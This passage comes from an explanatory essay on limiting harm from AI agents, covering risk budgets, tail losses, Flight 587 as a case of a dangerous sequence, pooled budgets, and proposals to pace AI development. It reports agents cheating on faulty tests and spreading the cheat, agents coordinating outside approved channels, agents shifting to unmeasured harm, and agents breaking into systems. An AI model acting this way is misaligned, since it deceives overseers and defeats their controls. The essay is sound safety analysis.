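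Real losses often have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare losses are enormous. Suppose that an action has a one in 10 chance of losing 10 dollars, a one in 100 chance of losing 100, and so on up to a one in a million chance of losing a million. Each of the six sizes adds 1 dollar to the average loss, for a total of 6 dollars per action. A record of 1,000 actions will usually contain only the three smallest sizes, so the average estimated from it will be about 3 dollars.

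One reply is to base the budget on the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a limiter that samples several possible results of a proposed action and scores the risk of each. It then averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the highest. That average must fit within what remains of one budget for the whole task, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones.

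The limiter was tested against attackers who tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. With the Llama 3 70B model, direct attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent without a defence and 71 percent with the best rival defence. When the instructions were hidden in material that the agent read, attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time with the limiter, 46 percent without a defence and 35 percent with the best rival. With Qwen2 72B, the limiter barely beat the best rival on hidden instructions. These rates measure how often attacks succeed, so they don't show whether the limiter reduced the largest losses. Sampling can also miss rare disasters. If a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample, 20 samples have a 98 percent chance of missing it.

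Chen warns that tail measures can also give inconsistent results from one step to the next. Suppose a coin toss decides an agent's next job. One job has a 1 percent chance of losing 100 dollars, and the other always loses 10. For either job, the average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases is 10 dollars. But before the toss, the worst 10 percent of cases includes every 100-dollar loss, and the average is 14.50 dollars. A limiter with a budget of 12 dollars would block the plan before the toss but allow it afterwards, whichever way the coin landed. The exponential measure in Chen's scheme avoids this problem.

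A hard cap on the loss from any one action is cruder than these measures, but it removes the tail of the loss distribution without requiring anyone to estimate it.

### Harm that builds up as the budget refills

A budget that refills treats old harm as if it had gone away. That is reasonable for a web page that failed to load yesterday, but not for a customer's address that has leaked. An agent allowed to leak ten customers' addresses a day can expose 3,650 people in a year without ever exceeding its limit.

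A budget's refill rate should depend on how fast the harm heals. If an agent adds ten units of harm a day and 1 percent of the outstanding harm heals each day, the total levels off at 1,000 units. If none of it heals, the total grows for as long as the agent runs.

The best response to lasting harm is an allowance that only a person can renew. An allowance of 500 addresses would stop this agent after 50 days. Before renewing it, the person has to find out how the agent used the 500, because renewing without checking would make the allowance work like an automatic refill.

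### Flight 587: safe movements in a dangerous sequence

A limiter that checks each action separately can't recognise a dangerous sequence. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a 4,800-dollar transfer. One such transfer is normal, but five in a row to the same destination are probably structuring, which means splitting a large sum to stay under a regulatory threshold.

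A cap on the running total catches the transfers because their amounts add up, but some sequences are harder to measure. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew through its wake. The first officer pushed the rudder fully right, then left, right, left and right within seven seconds. The tail fin broke off, and all 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

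The rudder travel limiter allowed 9.3° of rudder at 250 knots, and slightly more at the aircraft's 240. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the first movement alone would not have broken the fin. The investigators reconstructed the rudder angle and the sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft was moving sideways through the air:

| Seconds before the fin broke | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
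|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder | 11° left | 10.2° left | 10–11° right |
| Sideslip | 4° left | 7° left | 11–12° right |

The rudder angle stayed about the same size while the sideslip nearly tripled. By the end, the force on the fin was about twice the largest its designers expected in service. If the first officer had stopped moving the rudder at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have straightened itself. A cap on the running total of rudder movements wouldn't have helped, because left and right movements cancel out.

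The limiter's design also made the reversals easier. At 135 knots, full rudder took 65 pounds of force and 4 inches of pedal travel, but at 250 knots it took only 32 pounds and 1.2 inches. The NTSB suggested that the first officer might have believed he was using about 30 percent of the rudder when he was using all of it. An American Airlines manager testified that most pilots thought a rudder limiter would protect the aircraft's structure. The investigators blamed the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal movements, and named the rudder system and the airline's training as contributing factors.

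The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) eventually required stronger aircraft. Its old standard required the fin to withstand one full rudder movement. *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, requires new airliner designs with powered rudders to withstand a full movement followed by three full reversals. Further reversals add little force.

The manufacturers Airbus and Textron wanted the rule to cover only one reversal and preferred to improve training. But warnings had already failed to stop pilots from reversing the rudder repeatedly. In January 2008, a pilot on an Air Canada flight reversed it four times and exceeded the design limit by 29 percent. In two incidents before flight 587, the force exceeded 1.5 times the limit, and the fins survived only because they were stronger than the rules required. Pilots had also misunderstood another limit, the design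 manoeuvring speed, and the FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010) had to clarify that flying below it does not make repeated large control movements safe.

The FAA's solution widened the operating envelope, which an AI agent's operator can rarely do. The operator can instead limit the quantity that builds up, as a limiter on sideslip would have done for flight 587. If nobody knows what that quantity is, a limiter can compare recent actions with a list of dangerous sequences. Marín and Chaudhary have built software that does this but have not yet tested how well it works. The list can contain only sequences that somebody has thought of, and an agent with 50 kinds of action has more than 300 million possible five-action sequences.

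### Agents that fail together

Limits on each agent don't limit what a group can do. Mohammadi simulated purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, for a company that could tolerate a loss of 250,000 dollars in a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order was within its agent's limits. The table gives the company's loss as a multiple of the amount it could tolerate.

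| Number of agents | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | within tolerance | 2.4 | 9.7 | 48 |
| One pooled budget | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In a pooled budget, every order reserves part of the agent's, the team's and the company's allowances. If any of the three is too low, the limiter refuses the order. If the agent cancels the order, the reserved amount goes back. The simulated loss stayed at about half the limit because the limiter charged 52 percent of each order's value, while the average loss was 25 percent. The 52 percent charge was enough to cover the loss on 19 orders out of 20.

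The pooled budget let through all the routine orders before the rush, but only 14 percent of the orders during it. One busy agent can also use up everyone's allowance, so limits for each agent and team are still useful inside the pool.

The right size for the pool depends on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose 100 agents each fail on 2 percent of days, and the company can absorb ten failures a day. If the failures are independent, more than ten will happen on the same day about once in 500 years. If instead 44 agents fail together on one day in 22, and none fail on other days, the average failure rate is still 2 percent, but the company exceeds its limit about 17 times a year.

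There is good evidence that agents' failures can cluster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds.

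The gap between 44 and 2 percent may mean that agents copied each other, or that neighbours cheated for a shared reason. A separate experiment with the same model gives stronger evidence of copying. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record that agents could read, the share who cheated rose from 44 to 96 percent. The clustering matters more than its cause when setting the size of a pooled budget.

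The results also varied a lot with the task and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Isolating agents does not reliably make their failures independent. An August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated outside approved channels.

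Several measures can reduce clustering. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. A company could also use several different models, so that one bad update doesn't affect every agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that adding agents doesn't average out the harm from an update they all share. The paper recommends giving agents separate credentials, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the rest, and removing destructive permissions or restricting which agents have them.

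A limiter can also raise its charges when it detects many agents reacting to the same event. Mohammadi regards setting those charges as the main unsolved problem. Few people work on such questions, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures among multiple agents.

### Harm that the meter doesn't count

An agent uses none of its budget when it causes harm that the budget doesn't measure. If the agent earns its reward by finishing tasks, a tighter budget gives it a reason to replace measured harm with unmeasured harm.

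Suppose the refund agent handles 100 complaints a day and earns its reward by closing them. It can close a complaint with a 50-dollar refund or by promising a replacement product, which costs the shop 80 dollars but doesn't pass through the payment service. The shop then caps refunds at 2,000 dollars a day:

| | Refunds | Replacements | Recorded cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
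| Cap of $2,000 | 40 | 60 | $2,000 | $6,800 |

The shop's records show a saving of 60 percent, but its real costs have risen by 36 percent. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm.

Vaid's experiments show how strongly a flawed measure can influence agents. When told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams that weren't told this, and whose shared record was empty, cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, because agents can't tailor their code to them.

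In Mohammadi's scheme, the limiter charges any action it can't classify at the highest rate among the classes it might belong to. It can also keep separate accounts for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure. Both measures cover only actions that pass through the limiter, so the shop also needs to audit results. If staff picked two closed complaints a day at random and added up all the costs of each, they would have an 84 percent chance of finding a replacement on the first day. They would need about 500 days to find a harm that occurred in one complaint in 1,000.

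### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Refusing an action is a safe default only if the situation doesn't get worse while the system waits. A car's software might limit how hard the car brakes, so that a false detection doesn't cause a rear-end collision. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If the software limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car is still moving at almost 16 metres per second when it reaches an obstacle 25 metres away.

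Automatic failover has the same problem. Suppose 100 of a service's 300 servers die at once, and a limiter lets the system remove ten of them a minute. Over the next ten minutes, the service fails about as many requests as it would in two minutes of total outage. That is half the downtime that a 99.99 percent availability target allows in four weeks.

A limiter should therefore weigh the harm of refusing an action against the harm of allowing it. If a missed emergency stop does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above about 1 percent. A budget that counts only the harm from braking would restrict braking in these cases.

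The A300-600's designers had to make a similar choice. If the rudder limiter loses electrical power, it allows the full 30° of rudder travel. This leaves the fin unprotected at high speed, but it gives the pilot full use of the rudder, which may be essential if an engine fails just after takeoff.

Another solution is reserve authority, a small extra allowance that a system can use only in an emergency. The failover system could have a reserve of 100 removals, which becomes available when two independent monitors both report that a group of servers is dead. The system could then handle the whole failure at once, and a person would have to refill the reserve before the system could use it again.

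A person who holds the reserve authority has to recognise the emergency in time to use it. Flight 587's captain could have taken the controls. He asked "you all right?" about three seconds before the fin broke, but he couldn't easily see the first officer's pedals and apparently thought the wake was moving the aircraft. The NTSB called his response understandable.

Emergency authority is also easy to overuse, even without bad intentions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a real emergency, and a detector catches every emergency but also flags 1 percent of ordinary actions. About ten of every eleven emergency requests will then be false. People who see that many false alarms may start approving requests without checking them, much as a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks also has a reason to call ordinary work an emergency once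 its normal budget runs out.

The signal that unlocks the reserve should therefore come from instruments the agent can't control. The reserve should also cover only actions that reduce the danger, such as braking or disconnecting a server, and somebody should review each use. Mohammadi would also limit the approver, by capping how many requests it handles and how long it takes to answer. An attacker who can fool the monitors can still use up the reserve with a false emergency, leaving only the ordinary limit for the next real one.

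## Should AI development itself have a speed limit?

The refund agent stays the same while staff learn how far to trust it. AI models change faster because companies now use each model to help build the next, and a better model may build its successor sooner. The danger therefore depends on how much models improve in the time people need to understand one of them. In 2026, two economists worked out when a speed limit is the best rule for a risky technology, and AI companies began to propose limits of their own.

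### Learning by scaling up and by waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator and a firm with a new technology that is either good or bad for society. Nobody knows which at first, but they can learn in two ways. Scaling the technology up produces evidence but cannot be reversed. Waiting also produces evidence, because some side effects take time to appear, but it delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

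They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale the technology. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only the public evidence, so the cap changes as evidence comes in.

Suppose a technology is worth these amounts to society, in billions of dollars a year:

| | No use | Limited use | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
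| If it is safe | 0 | +10 | +40 |
| If it is dangerous | 0 | −10 | −100 |

The chance that it is safe is 80 percent. The technology lasts two years, its use can grow but never shrink, and public research will settle whether it is safe by the start of the second year. The regulator compares three plans:

1. Full use at once is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 a year on average, or 24 in total.
2. Limited use is worth 6 in the first year. In the second, use expands only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30. The total is 36.
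3. No use in the first year, then full use if the technology is safe, is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32.

The best cap therefore allows limited use in the first year and full use in the second if the research is reassuring. Compared with allowing full use immediately, this cap costs society $30 billion if the technology is safe and saves $180 billion if it isn't.

A firm that keeps all the gains but bears only a tenth of the harm would prefer full use at once, which is worth 60 to it, to starting small, which is worth 39.6. A fine of 15 billion dollars wouldn't stop it. The regulator can't work out a large enough fine without knowing how the firm values harm, but it doesn't need to know this for the cap to work.

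The best cap depends on the chance that the technology is safe. If that chance is below two-thirds, the first-year cap falls to zero, which is a pause. If it is above six-sevenths, there is no reason for a cap. People who disagree about whether to pause AI or slow it may accept the same reasoning but disagree about the odds.

### What the two theorems prove

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem shows that society does at least as well on average under this scheme as if the regulator had run the technology on public evidence alone. This holds whatever the firm learns privately and however much more willing it is to take risks. No other scheme guarantees more. In the example, the guaranteed average is 36. If the firm's own tests reveal a danger before the first year, the firm holds back voluntarily, because even a tenth of the harm would be a loss to it. Society's average then rises to 40.

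Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem addresses whether the regulator will keep its promises. Suppose it announces that the cap will stay at limited use for both years, whatever the research finds. If the technology proves safe, keeping that promise would cost society 30 billion dollars in the second year, so the firm has good reason to expect the regulator to raise the cap. The adaptive cap avoids this problem because the regulator never wants to depart from it. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, no other scheme has both this property and the best worst-case guarantee. For example, a bonus that grew as the firm approached the cap would tempt a firm with private bad news to continue, so the regulator would later want to withdraw the bonus.

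### What the theorems assume

The results depend heavily on irreversibility. If the regulator in the example could withdraw the technology after a year, immediate full use would be worth 44 and starting small only 38. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one the public has downloaded.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. If they knew no more after a year, starting with limited use and then expanding would be worth 18, less than the 24 from immediate full use. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if people can also use the time to make a dangerous technology safe.

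The cap must be impossible to break, and the model has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it. The regulator must also weigh the harm correctly. If it thought that full use of a dangerous technology would cost 20 billion dollars a year instead of 100 billion, it would allow full use at once, and society would get 24 billion instead of 36 billion.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their paper was last revised in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it also suggests that AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy.

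### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask for a slowdown itself.

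Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, citing the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building AI. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk, which in Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms means people have started to learn something by waiting.

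OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Because one incident triggered the pause, it was more like the stopping rule in a drug trial than a speed limit.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to pace development. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

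Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used part of that time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI progress. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime,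 although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85, whereas Häggström would stop the car.

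### Competition, delay and capture

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. Companies could agree to wait together, but Amodei notes that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

Countries have the same problem. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore pause research now and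 try to negotiate an international agreement. The lead might allow a two-month wait, but a national speed limit cannot provide ten years if safety takes that long.

Waiting also delays benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so a two-month delay would lead to at most about 10 million deaths, even if AI could prevent every death. Ten million is one in 800 of the 8 billion people alive, so counting only those lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Whether it would do so depends on how people use the two months.

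Another objection is that the largest companies would benefit from rules they helped to write. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is more convincing for audits and resident evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, than for the waiting period, which applies to companies at the frontier. Still, the wait would burden those companies less than it may seem, because they could sell the new model in the meantime. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law, and states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, which a company seeking only protection from competitors or lawsuits would be unlikely to request.

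Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that, under a limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump, much as features pile up during a release freeze and then reach users all at once. Thieves could also take the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the jump would make things worse overall only if its harm outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

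### Is AI really speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

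Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A rule that took effect at exactly 2 would have invited disputes over whether it applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

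AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain than its size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour, whether human or AI, and the computing power available for experiments:

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double the rate of progress, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5 if compute stayed fixed, but only by 2 if compute doubled as well. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute, and that counting this growth in compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up to less than half.

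Google DeepMind's statements are harder to interpret. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help. Google DeepMind and METR used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

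Common measures would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their compute. A regulator would still need outside evaluators to check the numbers, because a company near a limit has a reason to report low ones.

### What should the limit count?

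A cap on the compute used to train each model would not limit gains from better methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start.

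Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so a cap on all research compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Tadepalli and Lifland both favour this kind of cap, but it would have to tighten as AI improved. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI doubles the research labour, a regulator has to cut research compute by 57 percent to keep progress at the same rate.

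OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has tracked progress well, but it doesn't register what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal losses and very different abilities. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds two more models from Kaplan's comparison:

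| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | similar to o3 | lower than o3 | similar to GPT-4o | similar to GPT-4o |
| Capability score | 127 | 137 | 142.5 | 149 |

Lower loss means better prediction, so a tight limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, but allow o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks have contributed to some recent incidents.

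Companies could manipulate the loss too. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would get an infinitely bad score on ordinary text, no matter how capable it was. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Testing finished models comes closer to measuring the danger. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But a company gets these results only after it has built the model, so a regulator can rely on them to decide whether the company should use the model, not to prevent its training.

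Time is the easiest quantity to measure. An evaluator inside a company could check when a model finished training and whether researchers had started using it. Deciding which models have to wait is harder. If the rule covers only large improvements, a company could make ten small ones and never wait, just as Chen's agent split a large refund into coupons. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. A regulator could instead compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up.

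A waiting period also limits only how often a stronger model joins the research, not how much stronger it is. A company could save up its improvements for one large jump and wait once instead of five times. The wait would therefore need to be paired with a limit on the size of each jump, for the same reason that a token bucket needs a capacity as well as a refill rate. The length of the wait should also depend on evidence about how long evaluators need to understand a new model. If they regularly need four months, a 60-day wait is too short.
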